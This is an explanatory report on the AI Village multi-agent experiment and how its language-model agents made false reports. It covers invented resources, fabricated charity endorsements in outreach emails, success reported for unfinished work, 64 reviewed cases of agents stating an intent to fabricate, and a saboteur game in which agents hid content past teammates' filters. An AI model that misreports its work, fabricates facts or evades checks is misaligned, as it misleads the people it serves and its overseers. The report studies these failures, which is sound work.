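In late November 2025 the agents were writing blogs on Substack, a publishing platform. Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village on November 25, and the next evening a reader, Zack M. Davis, commented on one of its posts. He asked whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too "gullible" for long tasks in a world where other agents can say things it will take as instructions. His examples included the agents dropping their blogs to help o3 repair software left over from the poverty campaign, and Opus 4.5 saving a line of Yeats in its memory file because a stranger had told it the line would be important.

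The following morning Opus 4.5 answered the comment, then became convinced that it hadn't. The times are Pacific.

| Time | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:29 | | Mentions Davis's comment in the chat |
| 10:41 | Says that the comment is on its own blog and that it will answer | |
| 10:46 | | Reports having replied to Davis |
| 10:54 | Announces a "fourth false completion" after searching its own four posts | |
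| 10:57 | | Warns that it may have hallucinated the reply |
| 10:58 | | Notes that the comment would be on its own blog, not Sonnet 4.5's |
| By about 11:20 | | Declares the reply a confirmed hallucination and posts another |
| 12:01 | | Withdraws the confession |

Opus 4.5 posted its second reply between 10:58 and 11:20. At 10:58 it had not yet looked, and it later remarked that its first reply, which was up by 10:46, was 34 minutes older than the second. The first reply therefore went up no earlier than 10:24.

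One cause of the false alarm was that Sonnet 4.5 had confused itself with Opus 4.5. It had read in the chat that a Claude had received a comment from Davis, assumed it was that Claude, and even said it had mentioned the comment earlier. The Claude agents made this mistake often. Claude Opus 4.1 also thought the comment was addressed to it and wrote a post in response. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been in the Village since October, published a post about being new there that closely resembled Opus 4.5's.

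Opus 4.5 had found this first error by 10:58. It could have stopped there, because a search of Sonnet 4.5's blog couldn't show anything about a comment on Opus 4.5's own blog. But it went to check and took the empty reply form as proof that no reply existed, even though the icon it had clicked to open the form had the number 1 next to it, which suggested there was a reply.

Opus 4.5 also had reasons to doubt itself. It didn't remember writing the reply, and that same day it had answered some other comments twice without realizing it. According to AI Digest, it often ended a session one step too early, such as by typing an email but not clicking Send. A claim that it had left something undone therefore sounded likely. This made it a poor judge of this case, because its past mistakes couldn't show whether the reply was on the page.

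After posting the second reply, Opus 4.5 opened the post's main page and saw both replies. It then published "The Gullibility Problem", a post in answer to Davis's suggestion, in which it again said that it had hallucinated its first reply, but also mentioned that an earlier version of itself had replied. Ashika commented that Opus 4.5 hadn't hallucinated anything. Opus 4.5 then told the group that it had made a false negative, not a false positive. Its original report at 10:46 had been true, and it had been telling its teammates otherwise for about an hour.

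Sonnet 4.5's announcement made a false accusation based on a true observation. It correctly wrote that it had searched its four posts and couldn't find the comment, but the heading above wrongly called this a false completion. Two days of confusion about what different agents could see had made such mistakes easy. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) describes how o3 saw nine comments on one of its posts, while Haiku 4.5 saw seven and GPT-5.1 saw a heading for ten but no comments.

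The agents decided they were living in "divergent realities", but there are more ordinary explanations. Each agent has its own computer and its own copy of the shared code, which it has to update. Comment counts can differ if the pages load at different times or count replies differently. o3's repairs had not taken effect partly because it was editing a duplicate of the file in the wrong folder.

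Whatever the cause, GPT-5.1 responded by advising its teammates to make "vantage-specific claims", which state what an agent saw and from where. For example, a teammate who read "I can't find the comment on my blog" would have asked whether the agent was checking the right blog.

It isn't clear what the first three false completions were. Sonnet 4.5 said that all four had happened that day, and Opus 4.5 logged its imagined failure as "False Completion Instance #4", so the two were evidently using the same count. Since the agents started work at 10 a.m., the first three should be in the chat log between 10:00 and 10:54. They may have been emails that Opus 4.5 had typed but not sent, or steps in the failed software repair. Nobody has checked them, so they may also have been false alarms, like the fourth.

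In December 2026, AI Digest's page on Opus 4.5 still gave the log entry as an example of the agent auditing itself in public. The page mentioned the suspicion that Opus 4.5 had never posted the reply, but not that the reply had been there all along.

### Limits on email and the removal of o3

The staff's first general countermeasure was to tell the agents not to send unsolicited email, both by changing their prompt and by messaging them directly. Binksmith announced this on 26 December 2025, the day after the message to Rob Pike, in a response that Willison added to his article. Binksmith conceded that the staff should probably have done it when the agents began writing to organizations during the poverty campaign, 59 days before the announcement. The staff had published their own account of the false emails 35 days before the announcement.

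Binksmith's evidence that the instruction worked was his comment, on the day of the change, that the agents were "taking it on board". Willison at first thought it would be better to cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realized that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere, so some instruction would be needed anyway.

The staff later went further and began approving messages to strangers before agents sent them. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how much a message would help its recipient, or didn't consider it. The staff therefore approve a message if it offers the recipient substantial value, which is a separate question from whether it is true. If a message falsely says that a charity has adopted the agents' tool, the staff member reviewing it will catch the falsehood only by asking for the charity's email. Messages to AI agents outside the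 Village don't need approval.

These limits have reduced the number of people who could receive a false report. Neither Binksmith nor Willison gives a count of false claims before and after the limits, so their accounts don't show whether the agents' statements became more accurate.

The staff's most drastic measure was to remove o3, which Tekofsky attributes to "months of repeatedly spreading hallucinated information". The agent's page lists it as leaving on Sunday, 30 November 2025, but its memory file gives the time as 2 p.m. on Friday the 28th, and the last session on the page began eleven minutes before that, so it stopped work on Friday. The machine-written summary on the same page omits the staff's reason and calls o3 the team's "essential infrastructure backbone".

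Tekofsky found that agents were more truthful in late 2025 than earlier in the year. This is hard to attribute to o3's departure, because newer models were joining at the same time. GPT-5.2, for example, had not invented a phone or a budget as o3 had. Other agents also started false reports. The claims about Heifer International began with Sonnet 4.5, which stayed in the village. Removing o3 stopped it from drawing the whole group into searches and repairs, but what the other agents had already copied from it stayed in their notes.

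### Rules the agents made for themselves

In early September 2025 the agents became preoccupied with documenting what they thought were bugs in their software. When they tested these reports, they couldn't reproduce the problem in 48 percent of them, according to AI Digest's timeline. Some of the rest may have been mistakes too, because two agents can misclick in the same way.

At the end of that month, the staff asked the agents to give each other therapy. o3 proposed that everyone name a recurring problem and a phrase that teammates could use to interrupt it. It admitted that it tended to blame outside bugs instead of its own approach, and chose the phrase "Ground-truth check—can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?"

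Asking a teammate to try the same thing on another computer is better than asking "does anyone agree?" because it produces new evidence instead of just inviting agreement. The results of therapy week are less convincing. Claude Opus 4.1 interrupted a session in which Grok 4 kept pressing the Enter key, and Grok 4 stopped, but it repeated the pattern dozens of times over the following days. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had posted the same message 11 times in 17 minutes, later stayed quiet for nearly three hours. These examples show that a nudge can interrupt a loop, but not that agents became more accurate. In November, o3 was still making up data when it couldn't find real data.

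In the spring of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. By 19 June it had reached the 58th cycle of its investigation, and it cited the number of repetitions as evidence. The repetitions added little evidence because the same agent was running the same kind of test on the same machine. On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ran basic network tests, found that they contradicted its theory and retracted it the same afternoon.

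The agents also wrote down general principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's memory file from its retirement in February 2026 lists four "guardrails", including "Evidence, Not Invention". Under this rule, agents should rely on real artifacts and leave gaps instead of filling them with invented material. The file, which AI Digest reproduces in part, lists adoption as "29/29 repos compliant". A repository can comply by including the text of the rule, so this figure is weak evidence that the agents followed it. The total of 29 is also uncertain, because the same line lists 32 repositories with documentation.

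The evidence is better for a narrower rule, the sent-folder count that Opus 4.5 called "Law M". GPT-5.2 also used the label, which appears in Willison's screenshot of its email to the Carpentries. Opus 4.5 still ended sessions too early under Law M, but it reported accurately on the unfinished email to Pike. The rule worked because it specified one record to check and one change to look for.

### Hashes, live totals and independent reviewers

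In 2026 some agents began attaching SHA-256 hashes to their reports. According to AI Digest (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 supplied hashes for the other agents' work in the week of the June event. GPT-5.1 offered "hashes and deltas" (deltas are differences from an earlier version) that teammates could use as reference points for what was true. o3 had already put together "evidence bundles" with hashes during the poverty campaign.

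A hash, like those o3 gave for the missing contact lists, proves nothing unless someone else has the file and can repeat the calculation. If the results match, both parties have the same file, and it hasn't changed since the hash was posted. A teammate who accepts a posted hash without repeating the calculation is again agreeing without checking.

Later in June, GitHub suspended the agents' shared account, and the agents saved 17 bundles of changes to the first-aid website with a hash for each. The hashes were useful because a teammate who received a bundle could check that its contents hadn't changed on the way. While a bundle was only on its author's computer, nobody else could use its hash to verify anything.

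Even a matching hash doesn't show that a file's contents are true. Kimi K2.6's untranslated drafts would have had valid hashes. Other exact figures can also be misleading. During the June event, agents that weren't taking part monitored a data file that was stuck at 360 minutes. When the event had lasted 180 minutes, they recorded a ratio of exactly 2.000, which was arithmetically correct but meaningless.

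Live totals from an outside organization are much stronger evidence. In the spring of 2026 the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported on a forum for AI agents that two donors had given $65, "verified as of Day 367". Few outsiders could have known that Day 367 was 3 April, but the post also linked to a page that took its total directly from the donation platforms Every.org and DonorDrive. A careful donor would check the platforms directly, because the agents control the page.

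The agents' motto for this was "Verify the rails, not the custodians". Kozobarich thinks the instinct was sound but that the agents overdid it, putting more effort into proving the campaign was genuine than into finding donors. The rules against contacting strangers also limited their options.

For the census of AI agents in November 2026, they adopted a rule that requires somebody else to look. Whoever finds an agent may not approve its entry. According to Sonnet 4.5's notes, the reviewer must confirm three things:

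- The agent has a stable public page that opens without logging in.
- There is first-hand evidence that an AI runs it.
- It did something in public on or after 1 November, with a link to the action.

Reviewers also had to write an individual explanation for each entry, which made it harder to approve a batch without opening the links. Sonnet 4.5 caught teammates presenting paraphrases as exact quotations, and others caught it doing the same. The rule still needed enforcement, as Opus 4.5 repeatedly merged entries too early and had to be corrected. By 20 November the census had 2,021 published entries. The evidence for each is a public link, so an outsider can still check any of them.

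## Whether a false report was a mistake or intended

A checker can establish that a report is false without knowing why the agent made it, but the reason affects what to do next. An agent that misread its notes may correct itself when somebody asks it to open the original document, but an agent that planned the falsehood could repeat it. The reason also matters to developers, who can probably reduce accidental errors over time, as Tekofsky points out.

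### What would count as evidence of intent

The models in the Village write out some of their reasoning before they act, and viewers can read it on the website. The clearest evidence of intent, which Tekofsky calls a "smoking gun", would be an agent planning in its reasoning to say something it knows is untrue and then saying it. An agent that considers making up a figure but leaves it out hasn't deceived anyone, and a false figure with no such plan in the reasoning could be either a mistake or intended.

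In *When Agents Lie*, a study of language models playing repeated games, the agents first formed a private plan, then publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. When an agent broke its word, the researchers could use the private plan to tell whether it had already intended to or had changed its mind after the announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements were planned.

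That percentage can't be applied to the Village. The study found that it can vary for the same model. Village agents also don't have to state privately what they are about to tell their teammates, so their reasoning may not include it.

An agent's conduct can also point to intent. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that had to download a file with a broken download tool. Some wrote the contents themselves, saved them as a local file and told the user that the task had succeeded. If this all happens in one session, the error and the substitution are still in the agent's recent context, so faulty memory is an unlikely explanation. The agent might have meant the file as a temporary stand-in, but that would not explain why it reported success.

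A later admission is much weaker evidence of what an agent was thinking at the time, because agents tend to agree with whoever accuses them. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 confessed to having imagined a reply that it had in fact posted.

### The 64 cases of stated intent

By November 2025 the staff had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, and Tekofsky wrote that they hadn't noticed any clear proof that a model had lied on purpose. She knew such proof was possible because experiments elsewhere had occasionally caught models planning a lie in their reasoning and then telling it.

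False claims such as o3's made-up data and the Claude agents' invented partnerships with charities led the staff to search more systematically, by reviewing 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries for signs of intentional deception. Tekofsky reported the result in an article that the AI Village newsletter dates to 2 February 2026. In 64 cases, an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. The fabrications included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agent never took.

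The two findings are compatible because the first covered only what the staff had happened to see. The 64 cases in 109,000 summaries amount to about 1 in 1,700. If the cases were spread evenly, someone would have to read about 1,200 summaries to have a 50 percent chance of finding one. Some of the cases may also come from the weeks after the November article.

Agents in the Village have sometimes made things up on purpose, but it is much harder to tell which ones, or how often. Tekofsky gives the totals without explaining the method or breaking them down by model. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, which lists the project's articles, includes none on how the staff did the review. It is unclear whether people or a language model sorted the summaries, and whether anyone compared each suspected fabrication with the replay.

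The count also depends on which cases the staff chose to include. An agent that tests a form by typing in an invented name intentionally fabricates information, but it deceives nobody. Tekofsky's examples suggest that the staff were counting worse cases than this, and a published list of the 64 cases would show whether they were.

The figure of 1 in 1,700 is a rate per reasoning summary, not per report. Most reasoning in the Village comes before a click or a line of typing, when the agent isn't reporting anything, and including these steps makes the rate look tiny. The Village's public dataset has about 31 turns for each computer session. As a rough conversion, if there was one reviewed summary per turn, the 109,000 summaries would cover about 3,500 sessions, and the 64 cases would be one in every 55 sessions.

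The count of 64 cases also leaves out every false report that had no stated plan behind it. Across two campaigns, more than half of the roughly 300 outreach emails from four Claude agents contained errors. That is over 150 emails, more than twice the number of cases counted. In November, Tekofsky had found no declared intent to lie or exaggerate in the Claudes' reasoning about these emails.

The review may also have missed some cases of intent. A summary can easily leave out a passing remark such as "I'll make up a link", and a model may invent a detail while writing an email, without planning it first. Sometimes the wording is ambiguous. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented player numbers for the word puzzle, its reasoning mentioned only metrics "to demonstrate relevance", which an agent about to insert real numbers could also have written.

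Someone outside the staff could repeat the search on the Village's dataset, and AI Digest has offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the dataset. The most useful second review would start from known false reports and examine the reasoning just before each one. That could show what share of false reports had a stated plan behind them, which the existing count can't show.

### Placeholders that turned into facts

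Tekofsky thinks that many of o3's false claims began as placeholders, made-up data that fills a gap until the real data is available. In one trial, the staff gave o3 a fresh memory file and asked it to make a Twitter account. It got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. o3 still treated these as invented, so this was not yet a false report.

When o3 had to shorten its memory file, an entry such as "placeholder account name, replace later" could easily shrink to the account name alone. In a later session, o3 would find the name in its notes, assume it was real and tell the team that the account existed.

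On this account, o3 meant to invent the data but not to deceive anyone with it, and it believed the false report when it made it. Someone searching its reasoning at that point for a plan to say something false would find nothing, and o3 might have decided to use a placeholder days earlier.

To test the idea, Tekofsky compared how often o3 and the other models in the Village invented placeholders and then forgot they were fake. She found that o3 did this "a lot" and that none of the others had the habit. When agents with fresh memories had to create personal websites, o3 invented a person, Alex Doe. Because its memory was fresh, it could not have been copying the habit from old notes. o3 was also doing this in the Village itself while Tekofsky was writing the article, when o3's memory recorded "synthetic" data that it had created after failing to find the real data.

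These examples show the inventing more clearly than the forgetting. Tekofsky doesn't give counts for either. To show the forgetting, somebody would have to follow one placeholder through successive versions of the memory file, from an entry that labels it as fake to one that no longer does. This should be possible because the public dataset includes the agents' memory entries.

The explanation works well for claims about data, such as the list of 93 contacts for the event in the park, but not for the vote on o3's leadership. o3 made up that result when viewers asked for it, so it had no time to forget where the result had come from. o3 also insisted that it owned another agent's account with the survey service Typeform, and that the account needed an upgrade so the agents could survey more people.

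Tekofsky attributes claims of this second kind to an "assumption of ownership". She describes o3 as always the first to fill a gap, and says it kept making itself the owner or coordinator of a project. She writes that people watching the Village often felt o3 must be deceitful, although by November 2025 the staff had not caught it expressing an intent to lie. Some of the 64 cases may be o3's, since it was in the Village for most of 2025.

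### Two notes in Opus 4.1's memory file

Claude Opus 4.1 told other charities that Heifer International was deploying the agents' benefits tool around the world, although its memory file included a note of Heifer's rejection. The only other note Tekofsky found there on the subject was of Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof". The memory file is part of every prompt, so Opus 4.1 received both notes each time it wrote an email.

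Tekofsky's best guess is "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict. The first emails support this guess, since they mentioned both the rejection and the endorsement. An agent that had decided to hide the rejection would have had no reason to mention it.

The early emails can be read even more charitably. Two different people at Heifer had written to the two agents, so Opus 4.1 could have supposed that one turned the tool down while the other praised it. Sonnet 4.5 similarly announced that Heifer had declined the tool but validated it. An organization can do both, so the two notes didn't strictly contradict each other, and Opus 4.1 had no particular reason to think its teammate was wrong.

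The later emails can't be read that way. They said that a charity that had declined the tool was deploying it globally, and neither note mentioned deployment. According to Kozobarich, the agents had written the supposed validation into memory as an essential part of all future outreach, so their notes served partly as a sales script. This helps to explain how the claim grew. By the end, agents were telling people that Heifer used the tool for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut "manual screening time by 90%".

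Figures like these help show where an error came from. If an agent repeats a teammate's mistake, the detail should appear earlier in the chat or in the agent's notes. If the detail first appears in the agent's own email, the agent made it up, deliberately or not. By this test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were honestly mistaken in believing that Heifer liked the tool, because they hadn't seen the rejections. That mistake doesn't explain the additional charities that Haiku 4.5 invented or 3.7 Sonnet's line about addiction recovery.

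Agents have also readily adopted each other's errors in experiments outside the Village. Kozobarich describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory shared by many people. Researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about facts that anyone could check. The agents later reported the false claims as their own memories.

An agent can mistake a teammate's work for its own. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change while it runs in the Village. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an agent can therefore know what it did earlier only from its prompt and its memory file. If either contains a note that "Claude" sent an email, several agents could each conclude that they sent it. When a Claude agent falsely reports sending an email, another Claude may have sent it, and checking the other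 Claudes' sent folders could confirm this.

### Convenient claims with no stated plan

Faulty notes and mistaken teammates can't explain every false report. During the benchmark goal, Claude Opus 4 tested a web interface, gave up, and then reported that the interface worked and had extra features. No teammate had misled it, and if the test and the report came from the same session, it hadn't yet shortened its notes. Tekofsky counts this among the cases where an agent overreported its success and "should know better".

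The direction of the errors is also suspicious. If agents were merely confused, their mistakes should hurt them about as often as they help. Some did hurt, as when o3 believed that its shop had sold nothing when it had eight orders, or when Sonnet 4.5 understated its gain in Twitter followers by 46. But nearly all the false claims that Tekofsky quotes from the outreach emails made the agents' products sound more successful. She chose her examples to illustrate self-serving falsehoods, so they can't show how often errors helped or hurt overall. Even so, it would be odd for ordinary confusion to produce so many invented endorsements and no invented complaints.

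The agents had little to gain from false reports. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* notes that the staff don't reward or select agents for succeeding at their goals, and that the agents probably know this. A habit from training explains the reports better than agents calculating that they would benefit. If a developer's training rewards answers that look successful, a model can learn to produce them without planning to deceive each time. The Village staff can't test this because they don't train the models.

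### What planned deception looked like in a game

The staff have watched agents deceive on purpose, in the 2026 role-playing game whose saboteurs had to hide references to eggs. The Village had 12 agents at the time, and they could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, describes what the saboteurs did:

| Agent | What it did as saboteur | Outcome |
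|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Planned to write the team's egg-scanning procedure so that it could get an egg past it later, then backed out | Caught |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Announced its plan in the group chat | Caught |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Added omelettes and defended them when Gemini 3.1 objected | Caught |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refused the role at first, then played it when it got another chance | Caught |
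| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Also refused at first, then got an egg reference in | Not caught |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Used a visual shape, because the others' filters searched only for words | Not caught |

The better saboteurs thought about how their teammates would check the code. GPT-5.1 wanted to control the check, and Opus 4.6 found something that the check couldn't detect. Opus 4.5 had an innocent explanation ready when a teammate challenged it.

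The Heifer emails show no comparable effort at concealment. Sonnet 4.5 announced its interpretation of the rejection in a chat that the staff and the public could read, and Opus 4.1 left its own rejection in its notes. This makes a deliberate scheme less likely. The comparison is limited, though, because the game gave agents permission to deceive, so they had no reason to keep their plans out of their reasoning. An agent that wanted to deceive without permission might write less down.

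The game also showed that stated reasons can be unreliable. Sonnet 4.6 called its refusal "ethical", but Tekofsky considers this a rationalization, because its reasoning was about the risk that the others would vote it out and stop it from working on the game. If agents rationalize in their reasoning, a search through it can miss motives they never stated plainly.

Sonnet 4.5's denial that it had revealed its role is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kozobarich shows that the denial was false, but it could have been a bluff, which the game allowed. It could also have been a mistake, since an agent's prompt contains both its private memory and the public chat, and Sonnet 4.5 may have confused the two. The agent's reasoning just before the denial would be the best evidence of which it was.

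The other players also had trouble telling mistakes from sabotage. DeepSeek-V3.2 imagined a die roll and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed code badly, and Tekofsky found that the more capable agents could take such mistakes for sabotage.

### Whether to call it lying

The staff haven't settled on whether to call the false reports lies. Tekofsky declines to, because nobody knows what the agents' "true" intent was. Yet her article's subtitle in the AI Village newsletter is "Errors, hallucinations, and lies in the AI Village". A comment on Redwood Research's blog, apparently by the staff, cites the same article as an example of agents "lying".

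Tekofsky thinks the agents deserve blame. She argues that some of the falsehoods are so plainly self-serving that if a human had told them, "we'd still call foul", whether or not the human did it intentionally. If a salesperson told customers that a charity had adopted a product, despite having the charity's rejection letter, few people would accept "I got confused" as a full excuse. Someone who stands to benefit from a claim and has the evidence at hand ought to check it first. The customers would also be as misled as if the salesperson had lied.

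The main objection to calling these reports lies is that a liar knows the truth and wants somebody to believe something else. A witness who mixes up two dates says something untrue without lying. In the Village, calling a mistake a lie can also lead to the wrong remedy. Telling o3 not to lie would do nothing about an account name it had mistaken for a real one, but a rule that every placeholder must keep its label might help.

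The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't answer Tekofsky's point about blame, since people can be at fault for carelessness as well as for lying. It also leaves out a third possibility, that an agent writes whatever suits its purpose without considering whether it is true. One reader on Redwood Research's blog called similar behavior in AI models "BS-ing". The term describes 3.7 Sonnet's testimonials from teachers better than "lie" or "mistake" does. There were no real testimonials for the agent to misread, and its stated reasoning was about how to make the game look relevant and contained no plan to deceive anyone.

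Another reader there asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge its work accurately. One way is to give the agent the same work later as if somebody else had done it. If it still overlooks the broken buttons, it probably can't judge the work. If it finds them at once, it had the ability and either didn't look the first time or left the faults out of its report. The replay of the original session can help separate these two cases because it shows whether the agent ever pressed the buttons.

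## Which models made false reports most

Tekofsky, a member of the Village staff, compared the models of 2025 in two articles. OpenAI's o3 invented resources most often, while Anthropic's Claude agents exaggerated their results and sent most of the false emails. In November 2025 she named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 joined that December, and Tekofsky wrote in her review of the year that it had not invented resources the way o3 had.

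For the agents that joined in 2026, most of the evidence comes from AI Digest's machine-written agent pages. In the table, "strong" means staff checked the false reports against the record, and "moderate" means the agent admitted the error or a teammate's check exposed it. For agents still in the Village, hours are counted through late November or early December 2026.

| Agent | Developer | Time in the Village | Typical false report | Evidence |
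|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr–Nov 2025, 520 hours | Resources that didn't exist | Strong |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Apr 2025–Feb 2026, 793 hours | Invented testimonials and user numbers | Strong |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Apr 2025–late 2026, 2,038 hours | Its own misclicks reported as bugs | Strong |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May–Sep 2025, 220 hours | Unfinished tests reported as complete | Strong, but a short stay |
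| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | From Aug 2025 | A charity's adoption of a tool it had declined | Strong |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Since Aug 2025, 1,841 hours | Invented endorsements | Strong, but only seven emails |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Since Sep 2025, 1,493 hours | Wrong notes repeated as fact | Strong |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Since Oct 2025, 1,621 hours | Success announced before checking | Strong for 2025, moderate since |
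| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | Since Nov 2025, 1,586 hours | A review of code that didn't exist | Moderate, one case |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 2025–Mar 2026, 316 hours | A human operating its computer | Weak, one case |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Since Nov 2025, 1,643 hours | A last step reported as done | Moderate |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Since Dec 2025, 1,579 hours | Approvals without individual checks | Moderate |
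| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Since Mar 2026, 1,166 hours | Victories announced early | Moderate |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Since Mar 2026, 1,207 hours | Working buttons reported as broken | Moderate |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Since Apr 2026, 1,089 hours | Automatic signals counted as users | Moderate |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Since Apr 2026, 1,064 hours | Overstated benefits of its first-aid pages | Moderate |
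| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Since May 2026, 1,045 hours | Invented prices, names and sources | Moderate |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Since May 2026, 1,067 hours | Small miscounts | Moderate |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Since Jun 2026, 878 hours | A part-finished translation called complete | Moderate |

Some of these rows are based on very little evidence. GPT-5.1's entry comes from the 2026 saboteur game, in which deception was allowed. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, the agent wrote a verification report for a code change that didn't exist, confessed, and from then on checked the code itself before reporting. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro* page covers only 316 hours of work. Gemini 3 Pro's row is based on Tekofsky's remark that, during a chess game, the agent seemed to believe a person was operating its computer and needed coffee.

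An agent's developer is a poor guide to its honesty. OpenAI made o3 but also GPT-5.4, which AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* describes as underclaiming even when a bigger claim would have made it look better. Google made the agent with the honesty title but also Gemini 3.5 Flash, which, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, "fills gaps with confident invention".

### Total falsehoods, falsehoods per email and cost to the team

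The four Claude agents that wrote to charities and journalists produced more than 150 false emails, while GPT-5 produced at most seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro none. But the Claude agents also sent about 95 percent of the emails, so they would probably have had the highest total even if every agent had been equally truthful.

Dividing by the number of emails corrects for that but leaves too little data on the other models. More than half of the Claudes' emails contained errors. None of Gemini's seven did, though a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as 35 percent. GPT-5 followed the Claudes' pattern, but Tekofsky doesn't say how many of its seven emails were false. o3 wrote no outreach emails, so it has no error rate, but Tekofsky guesses that it would not have been very truthful.

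o3's false reports harmed the team most. Every agent in the Village lost more than eight hours to its imaginary list of 93 contacts. The Claudes' emails did their teammates little harm, since most bounced or disappeared, and the people harmed were a few dozen strangers. o3's habit is therefore the bigger concern when choosing an agent to coordinate a team, and the Claudes' when choosing one to write to customers.

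Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse by this measure than its title suggests. For two weeks in the summer of 2025, it mistook its own misclicks for software faults that had trapped it, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". According to Tekofsky, its claims of broken interfaces also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

She had allowed for this when she gave Gemini the title, calling the agent reliable "in its words about the world" but not about what counts as a bug. That is a large exception. A report that a button is broken is false if the button works, even if the agent believes it, and a teammate who acts on it still loses time. Gemini earned the title by not inventing flattering facts, so the title gives little assurance that its bug reports are accurate.

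### Hours, tasks and checkers

An agent that runs longer and posts more has more chances to make false statements in the chat. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro had posted 43,181 chat messages by late November 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7 had posted 1,285. At the same rate of false statements per message, Gemini would have made about 34 times as many as Claude.

The difference in hours matters most when comparing o3 with GPT-5.2. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had worked on 14 weekdays, for a total of 56 to 70 hours, while o3 had worked for 520 hours. At least four of o3's invented resources are well known: the event budget, the telephone, the contact list and, probably, the spreadsheet it spent a week looking for. Four in 520 hours is one every 130 hours, and an agent that invented resources at that rate would have a better than even chance of working for 70 hours without inventing any.

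o3 surely invented more than those four, which makes GPT-5.2's clean start somewhat more telling. Its later record is much better evidence. GPT-5.2 has now run for 1,579 hours, in which an agent with o3's rate would have invented about 12 resources, and AI Digest's *GPT-5.2* mentions none. A machine-written page could miss a few, but probably not a dozen that sent the whole group searching.

Rates like these should be calculated using hours from the Village's software, not from the agents. o3's memory file lists about 587 hours, while AI Digest lists 520. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's memory file lists 928, while AI Digest lists 793. The agents may have counted different things, but using their figures would still underestimate their rates of false reports by 11 to 15 percent.

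The agents also had different opportunities to make false claims. During the benchmark and the games contest, o3 was mostly logging bugs, so Tekofsky could not tell whether it would have exaggerated its results. GPT-5 arrived after the benchmark. The differences grew in 2026 because the staff split the agents between two chat rooms, #best and #rest, with separate goals. AI Digest reports that in one week, the agents in #best competed to be the best assistant to a series of human characters while those in #rest worked on other things.

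From July each agent had its own goal, and some goals made honesty easier. GPT-5.4 had to get its art hung in people's houses, and a person could confirm or deny that this had happened. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to maximize the wellbeing of other agents. According to AI Digest, it made a dashboard that listed 22 to 40 agents as "healthy, zero burnout", but no outside record could exist to check that claim.

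Role-play makes some cases harder to judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash quoted a price of $131.25 for a pack of paper at a named shop, and later admitted that this was "a simulated estimate generated without a live web search". The agents were acting out scenarios that week, and some invention was part of the task. But the shop was presented as a real supplier, and anyone who tried to order from it could have been misled. In the same exercise, Gemini gave names to a bookstore's staff. Claude Sonnet 5, playing the owner, asked where the names had come from, according to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

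Finally, the number of false claims found depends on how many people and agents check them. By late summer 2026, the agents together ran for 27 times as many hours a day as in the spring of 2025. A small staff had far more to follow, and teammates did more of the checking. In the census of AI agents, reviewers found that eleven of Gemini 3.5 Flash's summaries cited posts that didn't exist. Nobody examined o3's daily recaps that closely in 2025, so a newer agent's longer list of known errors may partly reflect better checking.

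Measuring the share of each agent's claims that its own command log contradicts would settle most of these problems. Claude Fable 5.1 set out to study this in September 2026. Its paper, which AI Digest calls a longitudinal study of 17 months of logs, compares what the agents said they did with the commands they ran. The agents it studied also reviewed the paper, and Fable 5.1's goal was to collect citations for it, so an outsider should repeat its counts on the public dataset before relying on them.

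### What the follow-through figures can show

AI Digest also publishes follow-through figures, which measure how often an agent carries out what other agents ask of it. The figure is 82 percent for o3, based on 51 requests, and 81 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on 116.

The staff saw these two agents very differently. They removed o3 for spreading false information, whereas Tekofsky had considered 3.7 Sonnet the most truthful-seeming agent in the Village until she read its emails. The follow-through figures cannot tell them apart. If p is an agent's share and n its number of requests, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n):

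- For o3, 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 51) = 0.105, so the range is about 72 to 93 percent.
- For 3.7 Sonnet, 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 116) = 0.071, so the range is about 74 to 88 percent.

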